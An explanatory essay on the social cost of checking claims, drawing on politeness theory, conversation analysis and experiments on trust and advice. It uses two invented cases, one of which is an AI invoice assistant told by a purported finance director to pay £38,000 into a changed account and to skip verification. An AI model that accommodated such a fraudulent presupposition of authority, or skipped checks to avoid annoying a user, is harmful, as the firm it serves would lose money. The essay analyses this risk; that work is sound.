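# Why reviewers and AI assistants skip checks that feel socially costly

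## What makes checking a claim a social act?

A check is any step someone takes to find out whether a claim is true, or whether an instruction is legitimate, before acting on it. Checks take time and effort. Many are also socially costly, meaning that the checker expects them to cause embarrassment, offence or damage to a relationship, because asking for proof can imply that the other person is careless or lying. People therefore sometimes skip checks they think they need. Sociologists and linguists have studied this kind of restraint since the 1950s, mostly in conversation between people. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people review AI output and AI assistants act on people's instructions.

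Two invented cases show the problem from each side. In the first, a junior analyst called Dana is the overseer, the person responsible for reviewing someone else's work. She has to check a report on suppliers, written by an AI system, before it goes to a client. The senior colleague who commissioned it has already sent it round with a note of praise. The report gives one supplier's defect rate as 2 per cent, but Dana remembers a figure closer to 6. She can ask her colleague where the 2 per cent came from, ask the AI system, look up the supplier's own figures, or sign the report off.

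In the second case, an AI assistant handles invoices for a small firm. A user giving the finance director's name writes that a regular supplier has changed banks and tells the assistant to pay £38,000 into the new account within the hour. The user is, or claims to be, one of the assistant's principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. The assistant can ask for confirmation, compare the account details with those on file, or pay.

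None of these checks is hard, but asking about the 2 per cent or the bank account shows the other person that someone doubts them.

### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. People usually make this claim implicitly, through what Goffman called a line, the pattern of speech and gesture that conveys their view of the situation and of the people in it, including themselves. When Dana's colleague praised the report, his line implied that he can tell good work from bad. Dana's question puts that in doubt, whatever she intends by it.

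Goffman argued that two rules govern most encounters: self-respect, which requires people to guard their own face, and considerateness, which requires them to guard everyone else's. Each participant therefore accepts the line the others take. Goffman called this acceptance "working" rather than "real" because people give lip service to judgments they do not share. In a footnote, he wrote that street salesmen know a reluctant customer may hide his doubts about the goods and buy them just to spare the salesman a humiliating scene.

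Goffman used the term "face-work" for the things people do to keep events consistent with face, and many of the practices he listed are ways to leave a claim unchallenged. People keep quiet about facts that would contradict what others have claimed for themselves, and they pretend not to notice a stumble. They also give carefully ambiguous answers, which Goffman noted can protect the other person's face even when they do nothing for that person's welfare. Philosophers of language have a narrower term, accommodation, for silently accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can go on. Delay makes a claim harder to question, because once someone has taken a line, others build their own responses on it. Dana would have found her question easier to ask before the report was circulated than she will after three more people have praised it.

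Someone who does speak up opens what Goffman called a corrective interchange. It has four moves: a challenge, an offering such as an explanation or apology, acceptance of the offering, and thanks. A demand for proof works as the challenge, and the challenger risks her own face as well as the other person's. If the other person refuses to answer, the challenger can let the matter drop, which exposes her challenge as a bluff, or she can retaliate or walk out, both of which Goffman thought usually did everyone considerable harm.

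Goffman distinguished "incidental" offences from gaffes and deliberate insults. People can foresee an incidental offence but commit it anyway, without spite, because the action has another purpose. Most checks fit this category well. When Dana checks a colleague's claim, she wants a correct report, and the colleague's annoyance is a by-product. Goffman supported these ideas with ethnographies, points of etiquette and anecdotes rather than measurements, so his essay helps describe holding back but doesn't estimate how often people do it.

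### Two kinds of face and five ways to ask

In *Politeness*, the linguists Brown and Levinson (1987) compared how speakers of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and British and American English phrase delicate things. They found close parallels across these unrelated languages and attributed them to a shared concern for face, which they divided in two. Positive face is the wish for approval, or more exactly the wish that one's own wants "be desirable to at least some others" (quoted in eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a university teaching page). Negative face is the wish that others not impede one's actions.

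A face-threatening act is an utterance or action that works against either wish. eLanguages lists disagreement, criticism and disapproval as threats to the hearer's positive face, and orders, requests and reminders as threats to their negative face. In teaching material from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, telling a friend that the story she wrote is bad hurts her positive face, and asking someone to send a document before the end of the day hurts their negative face.

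A request for proof both demands a colleague's time and hints that he may be wrong. "Please send me the source for the 2 per cent by this afternoon" gives him something to do, like the request for the document, but it also casts doubt on his figure, somewhat as the bad review did. An ordinary favour, such as lending a neighbour a ladder, involves no such doubt. Checking can threaten the checker's face too. Brown and Levinson counted apologies among the acts that threaten the speaker's own positive face, and Dana may have to apologise if the 2 per cent turns out to be right.

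Brown and Levinson listed five ways to handle a face-threatening act, from stating it baldly to saying nothing. eLanguages gives the example of a person at a bus stop who finds she has no money. She can demand some, ask in a friendly way, ask apologetically, remark aloud that she forgot to go to the bank, or walk home. Dana and the invoice assistant have the same five options. The wordings below are invented.

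| Option | Dana to her colleague | The assistant to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | "Where does the 2 per cent come from? Show me the source." | "I won't pay this until you prove who you are." |
| Positive politeness (warmth, common ground) | "Lovely report. Let's add the source for the 2 per cent so nobody can pick at it." | "Happy to get them paid. Let's confirm the new account together first." |
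| Negative politeness (deference, apology) | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly send me the source for the 2 per cent?" | "I'm sorry to hold this up. Would you mind confirming the change of account?" |
| Off record (a hint) | "Two per cent is lower than I'd have guessed." | "That isn't the account we have on file." |
| Leave the act undone | Signs the report off | Makes the payment |

The five form a smooth progression in wording, but not in how they work as checks. The first three all ask a question that calls for an answer. A hint lets the other person say "yes, isn't it good?" and move on. If Dana stays silent, she finds out nothing unless she looks up the figure herself.

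### Distance, power and imposition

Brown and Levinson held that speakers choose among the options by estimating how serious the threat is. Park (2008), in *Linguistic Politeness and Face-Work in Computer-Mediated Communication, Part 1*, gives their formula as

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

W is the weight of the face-threatening act x. D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is considered to be in the relevant culture. The heavier the act, the further down the list of options a speaker should go.

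Suppose Dana asks for the source of the 2 per cent, and each term runs from 0 to 5. These scores are made up to show how the formula works:

| Whom Dana asks | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior colleague in another department | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| A peer at the next desk | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A chatbot she uses every day | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R is the same for both people because the request is the same each time. It is zero for the chatbot, which doesn't have to give up an afternoon to find a source. Power contributes the most in the first row. Goffman quoted a cynical British civil servant who explained that when the public interest requires an official's removal, a junior clerk's feelings need no consideration, an Assistant Secretary's need some, and a Permanent Secretary's are a principal element in the situation.

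The chatbot's score is the doubtful one, because the formula presupposes a hearer with a face to lose, and whether people treat an AI system as having one is an empirical question. Even if they do not, the score stays low only while Dana and the chatbot are alone. Her colleague has publicly vouched for the report, so asking him about the chatbot's figure calls his judgment into question, and W goes back to 9. On these numbers, the social risk of doubting AI output depends more on the person who vouches for it than on the software.

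Questioning the man who claims to be finance director would also score high for a human clerk in the invoice assistant's place. He is a near-stranger with authority, and questioning him would delay a payment he calls urgent. Anyone trying to defraud the firm would want those conditions.

### What critics say about the theory

Brown and Levinson presented their model as universal, and many objections start with that claim. According to Haugh (2007), early critiques addressed specific points, including the concept of face, which Matsumoto disputed in 1988, and the habit of analysing one utterance at a time. Researchers studying Chinese and Polish concluded that the division into positive and negative face does not fit those societies. Park traces one source of the problem to how face is defined. Brown and Levinson treat it as a self-image that the individual wants, whereas Goffman derives it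 from a person's relations with a group. If face depends on the group, a question asked in front of the whole team should threaten the face of Dana's colleague more than the same question in a private message, but the formula has no term for the audience.

Other critics object to the label. Locher and Watts (2005) argue that Brown and Levinson produced a theory of face-work, because it deals only with how people soften face-threatening acts, and that calling it a theory of politeness stretches the word beyond what people themselves consider polite. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, thinks some of the debate would go away if scholars kept the everyday notion of politeness separate from the technical one. Neither point matters much here, since the theory deals with softening threats, which is the problem a checker has.

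The plus signs in Brown and Levinson's formula are a more serious problem. In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, Pinker (2007) reports that experiments support much of their theory. Polite wordings do sound more polite, and power and imposition both make a difference. But Brown and Levinson assumed one scale of threat and one matching scale of politeness, whereas Pinker reads the literature as showing that people match particular remedies to particular threats. They criticise a friend with warmth and ask for a large favour with deference. Asking for proof is awkward because it needs both remedies. "So sorry to trouble you" makes up for the imposition but doesn't address the suspicion that the request conveys.

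Lee and Pinker tested the formula directly in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*. In their first experiment, 114 people read about a new employee at a finance firm who needs help with a statistical analysis. The story had eight versions, which varied whether the person he asks was another new employee or his supervisor, whether that person was his college roommate of three years or someone he hardly knew, and whether the job would take 10 to 15 minutes or more than three hours. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to use each of five wordings of the request.

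With all three factors low, the blunt request ("Please help me out with this analysis") scored 4.52. Social distance lowered that score by 1.17 points and power by 0.37. Imposition lowered it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although participants had clearly noticed that three hours is a bigger request. Giving each term its own weight could account for these unequal effects, but the results for the most oblique hint are harder to reconcile with the formula. Power and distance made the hint less likely, by 0.46 and 0.77 points, while imposition made it more likely, by 0.26. If the three factors simply contributed to a single total, they should all have changed the hint's likelihood in the same direction.

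Hints also did poorly in all eight versions, where the deferential request was the most popular choice and the two hints together never got more than 34 per cent. Hints were more popular when the speaker could not tell whether the hearer was friend or foe. In those cases, 58 per cent chose a hint for offering a policeman a bribe, and 86 per cent chose one for a veiled threat. Lee and Pinker attribute this to deniability, since a speaker who has only hinted can deny the bribe or threat if the hearer turns out to be hostile.

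All of this concerns requests for help in imagined scenes, not requests for proof. Still, the invoice assistant's situation looks more like the bribe than the favour, because the assistant does not know whether the user is honest. A hint about the account on file would let an honest finance director clear things up without being accused, but it would also let a fraudster reply "yes, they've moved" and continue the fraud.

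The formula may fit checking worst when people are close. Less distance means a lower W, so the peer at the next desk should be easy to question, and Lee and Pinker's participants did expect blunter requests between old roommates. But Pinker also draws on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who argues that friends and families share without keeping count, and that spelling out who owes what undermines the relationship. Asking a close friend for a receipt feels worse than asking a stranger for one. If asking for proof is like asking for a receipt, the 3 in the table is too low, and the colleagues who know each other best may check each other least. None of these experiments tested that.

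### Visible and private checks

Dana could also check the claim without asking anyone, by opening the supplier's published figures. A check is visible if the other party can notice it, as with a request for evidence, and private if they can't, as with looking something up. The same check can be visible to one party and not to another. If the invoice assistant contacts the supplier through the details on file, the supplier notices but the user may not.

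The distinction matters because face depends much more on what people openly acknowledge than on what they privately think. Dana's colleague may well suspect that she has doubts, but as long as she keeps them to herself, he need not respond and both can carry on as before. *It Hurts to Ask* (Bénabou, Jaroszewicz and Loewenstein, 2022) models a version of this mathematically for requests for help. In the model, one person knows how much help he needs, and the other knows how much she cares about him. Asking makes the need common knowledge, meaning that each knows it and knows that the other knows. She can then no longer plead ignorance, and he learns from a refusal how little he matters to her.

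In their model, people may fail to ask for help even when most helpers would say yes. A greater need can make them less likely to ask, because a refusal in a real emergency is a worse sign about the relationship than a refusal over something trivial. A request for proof also turns a private doubt into common knowledge, and it too can be refused. If the parallel holds, some people will avoid the checks that matter most, because an evasive answer would be hardest to live with in those cases. The parallel is only suggestive, since the model is a theory about help and does not compare visible with private checks.

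Private checks often take longer than asking someone, and they can't uncover some facts. Dana can look up a defect rate, but only her colleague knows whether he read the report before he praised it.

### A rule for when to check

A simple rule, made up here for illustration and taken from no study, puts these costs side by side. Check when

$$p \times d \times L > e + s$$

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss that catching the error would avoid, e is the effort of checking and s is the social cost. Part of s may be what psychologists call insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting advice will tell the adviser that one suspects them of bias.

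Suppose Dana thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a figure is wrong, so p = 0.05. If it is wrong, asking her colleague would expose the mistake four times in five, so d = 0.8. Sending the client a wrong figure would cost £1,000. Dana values the effort of asking at £15 and would pay £30 to avoid the awkwardness, so s = £30. The expected benefit of asking is 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40, and the cost is £15 + £30 = £45, so she skips the check. If asking weren't awkward (s = 0), the cost would be £15 and she would ask.

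If Dana had no social reason to hold back, she would check any claim with more than about a 1.9 per cent chance of being wrong. Because she does have one, her threshold rises to about 5.6 per cent, and she leaves claims between those two figures unchecked for social reasons alone.

Softer wording does not always help. Suppose a hint lowers the social cost s to £10 but works only half as often, so that d falls to 0.4. The benefit is then £20 and the cost £25, so the hint is not worth giving. A private check does better if looking the figure up takes £25 of effort, carries no social cost and catches an error 70 per cent of the time. Its benefit of £35 exceeds its cost of £25, even though it is slower than asking and less likely to catch an error.

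For the invoice assistant, s stands for the nearest equivalent to embarrassment, which is whatever weight its training, or the firm that deploys it, puts on not annoying the user.

The sums so far also count the whole £1,000 as Dana's own loss. In practice, the client and the firm bear most of the cost of a wrong figure, while she bears all the awkwardness of asking. If she feels only a quarter of the loss, the benefit to her of asking falls to £10. The effort of asking is equivalent to £15, so she would not ask even if it weren't awkward at all.

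## How do people voice doubt in conversation, and what do they let pass?

The calculations in Dana's case assumed that she knows she has a doubt and weighs whether to raise it. Recordings of ordinary conversation show what people do with doubts when they have no time to calculate. Conversation analysts transcribe these recordings and time silences to a tenth of a second, and they have paid particular attention to moments when something goes wrong.

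### Asking "what?"

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for fixing trouble in talk, whether someone has misheard, misunderstood or got a fact wrong. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, separated starting a repair from completing it, because different people often do each. A listener can start one with "Huh?", with a question word such as "Who?", by repeating the doubtful words, or with "You mean...?". The speaker then usually completes it. In one of their transcripts, a student mentions getting home by ten past one on certain days. Without saying that the student is wrong, the listener repeats "One ten?", and the student changes the time to two o'clock, explaining that class ends at ten past one.

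In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation between families and friends in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes, in which a listener started a "repair" by prompting the speaker to clarify or confirm something. Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three basic methods: an open request ("Huh?"), a request about one part of what was said ("Who?"), and an offer to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific method they could, which left the speaker less to do. Nearly half of their prompts repeated some or all of the speaker's words.

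These were problems of hearing and understanding, and the study has no count of how often people question the truth of a statement they understood. But Dana could express doubt by saying "Two per cent?" to her colleague as if she had misheard. Schegloff and colleagues note that listeners regularly use such prompts to lead up to a disagreement, and that speakers understand them that way, so her colleague might well realise that she doubts the figure.

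Repair catches slips of the tongue much better than false beliefs, because a question like "Two per cent?" works only if the speaker knows better. The student knew when class ended and had only misspoken. Dana's colleague got his figure from the report and may believe it, in which case he will simply confirm it. Schegloff and colleagues give an example of such a confirmation, in which a caller asks "As a teacher?" and gets the answer "Yes."

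### Leaving the correction to the speaker

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them, partly because they get the first chance. A speaker can fix a mistake in mid-sentence or in the short gap afterward, whereas listeners rarely interrupt to point one out and often wait slightly longer than usual before replying. One speaker in the transcripts says that a store has terra cotta floors, then pauses. The listener stays silent, which gives the speaker time to add, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo."

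Listeners who step in generally point to the problem and let the speaker fix it, even when they know the answer. In another transcript, someone says it is about three o'clock and plans a phone call accordingly. The listener asks what time it is, and the speaker says three again. The listener replies, "I thought it was earlier", without saying what the time is, and the speaker changes it to two and apologises.

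Listeners tend to soften outright corrections by phrasing them as guesses ("Quail, I think"), questions ("You mean narrow?") or jokes. Disagreement follows a similar pattern. Drawing on work by the sociologist Anita Pomerantz, Schegloff and colleagues say that "dispreferred" responses come late, often after other words, and sometimes in the form of the response the other speaker would have preferred. Dana would be doing all three if she paused and then said, "Well, yes, it's a great report, although I did wonder about the 2 per cent."

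Listeners probably hold back corrections partly out of politeness, but Schegloff and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. They use "preference" as a technical term for how conversation is organised, and explicitly not for what the participants want. A listener who understood a remark well enough to correct it also understood it well enough to answer it, and an answer would move the conversation forward, so listeners mostly answer. A confident correction interrupts that progress for no apparent reason, so speakers tend to hear it as disagreement.

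The authors noticed one apparent exception in limited material. Adults seem to correct children fairly freely, and the authors suggest that the same may apply to anyone still learning to do something. If so, an adult who receives a flat correction is being treated like a beginner, which would help explain why it threatens face.

Their evidence comes from close reading of transcripts and doesn't include a count of how many errors went uncorrected. The transcripts also record speech, where a speaker might catch a mistake during a pause. A written report has no such pause, and its readers' questions are easier to ignore. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start repairs but that many are never completed.

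### Errors that listeners let through

Listeners sometimes let a mistake pass when they clearly could correct it. *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* (Jefferson, 2007) collects a few examples. In one phone call, Claire is explaining to Sara why a bridge game fell through and says that Sara has a class on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Fridays. It is Sara's own class, and the last day should be Thursday, but she says "Mm hm". She says it again after Claire corrects herself. In another call, a woman tells her son Edgar that his gardener won't want to work "twice a week" for each of them, when she means twice a month. Edgar starts to answer as if nothing were wrong, and after she corrects herself he begins the same answer again.

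Jefferson suggests that a listener who repeats the response treats both the error and the failure to mention it as too small to matter. She thinks people who get caught letting a mistake go usually explain, "I knew what you meant." She calls this explanation plausible but absurd, because nobody can correct a mistake without knowing what the speaker meant.

Jefferson also suspects that these listeners had partly stopped listening. Before the error, most of them had been saying little except "yeah" and "mm hm" for some time. Jefferson let an error pass herself while she was drafting the paper. Her mother, talking about a neighbour who had run out of funds, said the woman's money "isn't finite", and Jefferson said "Uh huh". When her mother changed it to "infinite", Jefferson replied, "Oh right right!" and realised she had just done what she was writing about.

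Jefferson called her notes preliminary. She found the errors because the speakers corrected them, so her notes leave out errors that were never corrected. Claire and Edgar's mother both corrected themselves almost at once, so nobody can tell whether Sara or Edgar would have spoken up a few seconds later.

People who speak a shared language imperfectly have more to let pass. In *The discursive accomplishment of normality*, Firth (1996) studied managers doing business in English when it was nobody's first language, and described how they made odd or ungrammatical talk seem normal. Researchers in this field call one such habit "let it pass", in which the listener puts off asking about an unclear expression and carries on. This often does no harm because the unclear part doesn't affect what the two people are trying to do, but it becomes risky when the listener misjudges which parts matter.

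### Premises nobody stops to question

A claim is easiest to challenge when it is the point of the sentence. Sentences also take things for granted, which philosophers call presuppositions. "All Fred's children are asleep" presupposes that Fred has children. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) observed that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable by presupposing too much. If a remark needs a premise that nobody had granted, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", provided that no one objects. He called this the rule of accommodation. In conversation, what is taken for granted tends to change so that the remark becomes acceptable, whereas a baseball batter who walks to first base after three balls, when he needs four, has broken the rules.

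Suppose that the supplier's real defect rate is 6 per cent and someone in a meeting asks Dana this invented question:

> "Now that the supplier has cut its defect rate to 2 per cent, should we offer it a three-year or a five-year contract?"

The people in the meeting had not taken the 2 per cent figure for granted before the question, but the words "now that" require it to be true. Because the question is about the length of the contract, Dana can answer "three", "five" or even "neither" without challenging the figure. If she says "three", the meeting's participants then take the figure for granted, and the next speaker can build on it by asking why a supplier that good shouldn't get five.

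If the same person had said, "The supplier's defect rate is 2 per cent", Dana could have replied "Is it?" without changing the subject. Instead, she has to interrupt a discussion about contracts to start one about defects, which takes more effort and makes her doubt more conspicuous.

People can accommodate a premise without believing it. Lewis allows that they may take something for granted sincerely or just for the sake of argument, so Dana can answer "three" and still think the rate is 6. He also says the rule holds only "within certain limits", but doesn't list them. One obvious candidate comes from a question in an MIT teaching handout, headed *Lewis*, about whether people who would accept a new premise to fill a gap would also give up an existing belief. If they wouldn't, Dana's memory of a figure near 6 gives her some protection that a colleague with no figure in mind lacks.

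In his second example, Lewis imagines a master who controls what a slave may do. If the master says that something forbidden is now permissible, it becomes permissible because he said so. A finance director may have a similar power over the firm's payment rules, so that writing "you can skip the usual call to the supplier this time" makes it permissible to skip the call. A fraudster who writes the same sentence doesn't change the rules, but the sentence presupposes that its writer has the director's authority. If the invoice assistant accommodates this premise, it will treat the waiver as real.

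### How much do people check by default?

A person who goes along with a claim may or may not have privately assessed it, and researchers disagree about how much people make such assessments. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note that people depend heavily on what others tell them, which leaves them open to accidental and deliberate misinformation. They argue that humans therefore have a set of mental mechanisms for judging whether a source and its message deserve belief, a capacity they call epistemic vigilance. On this view, understanding a statement and accepting it are separate steps, and vigilance governs the second.

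According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others say, and don't consider that it might be deceptive, unless something triggers suspicion. Possible triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a warning from a third party, and a statement the listener already knows is false. Levine thinks this default is mostly good, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work without it. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he calls assessing every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden".

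Both theories predict that Dana will doubt the 2 per cent, since it clashes with what she remembers. They differ on the rest of the report, where she has no figures of her own to compare. Levine would expect her to read those pages without wondering whether they are true. Sperber and colleagues' theory leaves more room for some background assessment, for instance of whether the numbers fit together. Counting the claims she accepts won't show which theory is right, because both are compatible with her accepting nearly all of them.

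If Levine is right, politeness can explain only a minority of skipped checks, because most unchecked claims never raise a doubt for people to suppress. Making questions less awkward would then help only with claims that had already aroused suspicion. His theory is about deception, though, and honest mistakes may be even harder to catch, because someone who sincerely believes a wrong figure has no motive to lie and no reason to look evasive.

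### Three reasons for silence

If Dana says nothing about the 2 per cent, she may not have noticed a problem, she may have noticed one and decided it didn't matter, or she may have thought it mattered but held back to avoid offending her colleague or embarrassing herself. Social cost explains her silence only in the third case. In the rule for when to check, that cost is s, while a trivial error has a small L, the loss that a check would avoid. The rule doesn't apply to an error she hasn't noticed.

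Listeners who miss an error and listeners who notice it but let it pass can sound the same on a recording. Jefferson asked whether the listener knew enough to spot the error, which rules out some who couldn't have noticed it but doesn't prove that the rest did. The listener's reaction to a later correction gives a little more evidence. "Oh right right!" suggests that the listener had missed the error, while a second "Mm hm" is at least consistent with having let it go. But people can also use that moment to make their earlier silence look better. Jefferson's grandmother once complained in the car that she had thought they weren't going to stop at "that green light", paused, and changed it to red. Jefferson's mother, who was driving, said, "Red light. That's right", as though she had been waiting patiently for the correction. Jefferson points out that she may instead have been silently fuming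 about the criticism of her driving.

Experiments can do better, because a researcher can plant the same error each time and change the circumstances. The three explanations predict different results:

| Why Dana is silent | Asked privately what she thought of the report | When the figure matters more | When she can look it up unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice | Mentions no problem | Stays silent | Doesn't look |
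| She thought it trivial | May mention it in passing | Speaks up | Doesn't bother |
| She held back | Mentions it | Speaks up only if the stakes outweigh the awkwardness | Looks it up |

The private question has to be general. Asking Dana whether she trusts the 2 per cent would give her a reason to doubt it, and she might then report a suspicion she never had while reading.

Another test is to vary who makes the claim. If politeness keeps people from voicing doubt, they should question a boss less than a peer. But Dana may also question her boss less because she assumes he is right. Fewer questions to senior people are evidence of politeness only if the people who kept quiet privately doubted what they heard.

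## Why does withholding trust feel like an insult?

Psychologists and economists use a simple game to compare what people privately expect of a stranger with how they treat that stranger.

### Trusting strangers against the odds

*Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the trust game in which two players, Atouf and Bassam, each start with 100 dirhams. If Atouf keeps his money, the game ends. If he hands it to Bassam, the experimenter quadruples it, which leaves Bassam with 500 dirhams. Bassam can then keep it all or split it evenly, leaving each with 250. The players are usually strangers who play once and cannot talk, so Atouf has no promise to rely on and no chance to retaliate.

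If Atouf cared only about money, he would hand it over only when the odds were good. Suppose someone can keep $5 or give it up for a chance of getting $10 back. The bet makes money on average only if that chance is above 50 per cent, and anyone who dislikes risk would need better odds still.

*Trust at Zero Acquaintance* (Dunning et al., 2014) argues that people trust strangers far more often than their cynicism about others and their usual tolerance for risk would predict. In one comparison, people knew they had a 46 per cent chance of getting money back. When the outcome depended on another person, 54 per cent took the bet, but only 29 per cent did when it was a lottery.

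Dunning and colleagues attribute the gap to a norm of respect for other people's character. Keeping the money suggests that the other player would have pocketed it, and people feel they should treat a stranger as honest even if they privately doubt it. In Brown and Levinson's terms, distrust threatens the stranger's positive face, the wish for approval. Participants thought they should trust the other player, and emotions tied to social duty, such as guilt and anxiety, accounted for a significant part of the excess trust.

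The lottery comparison alone doesn't prove this, because handing over money also gives the other player a chance to get richer, while a lottery ticket benefits nobody else. Some of the 54 per cent may just have been generous. Better evidence comes from versions of the game that removed respect as an issue, in which trust rates fell sharply. For example, if a coin toss decided whether Atouf got anything back, he could keep his money without implying anything about Bassam.

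If this account is right, Dana might approve a figure she thinks is probably wrong, because doubting it would feel like doubting her colleague. She should also find it easier to doubt a machine, provided she doesn't see it as having a character to insult. Atouf can only trust Bassam or refuse, but Dana can also ask for the source and trust her colleague once she has seen it. Asking for proof may therefore be less insulting than refusing to trust, though the game can't show how much less.

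### Advice that is hard to refuse

Turning down advice can also imply distrust, and it can become harder when the adviser admits to having something to gain. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) with members of the public in Pittsburgh. They paired 120 "choosers" with advisers they didn't know. Each chooser read a list of the prizes and the adviser's recommendation, then picked one of two dice rolls, A or B. A was plainly better. In a pre-test, 98 per cent of people preferred it, and they would have paid about $30 for its prizes, compared with about $11 for B's.

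Some of the advisers would get a dice roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. When these advisers kept quiet about this, 42 per cent of choosers picked B, compared with 76 per cent when the advisers had to disclose it in writing. Choosers had the full list of prizes and on average rated A more attractive, so the disclosure hadn't misled them into thinking B was better. Among choosers whose advisers recommended B, those who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

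Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. Once both people know that the adviser gains from B, the disclosure works like a request for a favour, and the chooser has to refuse the adviser in person. In later experiments in the series, the pressure was lower when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser and chooser did not both know about it, when the chooser decided in private, or when the chooser could change their mind later. The effect of shared knowledge fits Bénabou and colleagues' model of asking for help, in which common knowledge also creates the pressure.

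### The fear of seeming to accuse someone

The same three researchers later ran four experiments on insinuation anxiety, the fear of seeming to accuse an adviser of bias. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he earns a fee for each patient he refers to a clinical trial. If she declines to join, he may think she is refusing because of the fee, even if she is just happy with her current drug. People tend to regard bias from such a fee as deliberate corruption, so her refusal can come close to accusing him of it.

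People affected by the panhandler effect don't want to seem unhelpful, while those with insinuation anxiety don't want to seem distrustful. The researchers illustrate the difference with a used car. Customers don't trust used-car salesmen, and the salesmen know it, so a customer who walks away insinuates nothing new, though she may still feel bad for a salesman who says he'll lose his job without the sale. But if the seller is a close friend, walking away could suggest that she thinks he cares more about the profit than about her. Dana's colleague is more like the friend, because colleagues are supposed to give each other honest figures.

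In the first three experiments, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two options. The first had 112 participants, about half of whom heard the doctor add that he would receive a referral fee. Those who heard about the fee worried more that he would think they suspected him of bias, averaging 3.13 on a five-point scale compared with 2.41 for the others. They also reported less trust (3.68 compared with 4.02), but the two groups were about equally likely to follow the advice.

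The second experiment, with 785 participants, varied who disclosed the doctor's interest. He recommended either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a centre he partly owned. Some participants heard about his interest from him, some heard the same words but also read that the law required him to say them, and some read about it on a sheet of paper from the clinic's receptionist. These were the average scores, again out of five:

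| Who disclosed the doctor's interest | Trust | Insinuation anxiety | Likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| The doctor | 3.41 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| The doctor, as the law required | 3.47 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| The clinic, on paper | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.89 |

All three disclosures reduced trust by a similar amount, but the clinic's sheet caused less anxiety, and participants who read it were the least likely to follow the advice. A patient who learns about the money from the sheet rather than from the doctor reveals less about what she thinks of him if she refuses his advice. The drop in anxiety is modest, though, and while it is statistically significant compared with the legally required disclosure, it is not quite significant compared with the voluntary one (p = 0.09).

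In the third experiment, 485 university alumni heard a doctor recommend a clinical trial. Some also heard him say that he was on the research team and that their taking part would help his career. This disclosure raised anxiety and lowered trust, whether he said that plenty of other patients were eligible or that the study was only a few participants short. Participants' wish to help him hardly changed, which is good evidence that insinuation anxiety and the panhandler effect are different. Participants who instead heard him say he had nothing to gain were less anxious than those who heard nothing about his interests.

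### Two opposing forces

Disclosure didn't make people more likely to follow the advice in any of the medical scenarios, and it made them less likely to in the second and third. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects of disclosure, which gives patients a reason to refuse but also makes refusing more awkward.

In the rule for when to check, disclosure raises both p, the chance that a claim is wrong, and s, the social cost of checking. Suppose Dana's colleague mentions that his bonus depends on how well the supplier does, and she now sees an 8 per cent chance, up from 5, that the 2 per cent figure is wrong. With the other invented figures unchanged, the expected benefit of asking is 0.08 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £64, and the effort still costs her £15. If his remark raises the social cost from £30 to £40, the total cost is £55 and she asks. If it raises the social cost to £60, the total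 is £75 and she says nothing, even though she is more suspicious than before.

The researchers expected the awkwardness to matter more in person, because people tend to underestimate how anxious they would feel in a situation they are only imagining. For their fourth experiment, they recruited 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A middle-aged man in business casual clothes paid each passenger $5 for filling in a short survey, then offered to swap the cash for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average payout of $4.72.

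Eight per cent of passengers chose the lottery when the man made no recommendation, and 20 per cent did when he recommended it. When he first said that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, the figure rose to 42 per cent. Only 17 per cent chose the lottery when he warned them instead that it carried some risk, so the extra conversation doesn't explain the rise. Passengers who heard about the bonus also trusted him less.

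This is strong evidence that people can follow advice more while trusting the adviser less, but weaker evidence that insinuation anxiety is the reason. Anxiety rose from 2.59 to 2.89, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the two questions used to measure it was whether passengers had felt uncomfortable because they suspected bias, so their answers could reflect suspicion itself as well as fear of showing it. The panhandler effect may also have contributed, since the man was openly asking for something that would earn him money.

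The result also came almost entirely from women. The share of women who took the recommended lottery rose from 15 to 47 per cent when the adviser disclosed the bonus, while the share of men went from 32 to 29 per cent. Only 21 men heard about the bonus, and the researchers had not predicted the difference. They suggest that the women may have expected the man to put their interests first or seen him as having more authority. The second explanation would fit politeness theory, since power is one of the terms in Brown and Levinson's formula, but the experiment didn't vary the adviser's sex or status.

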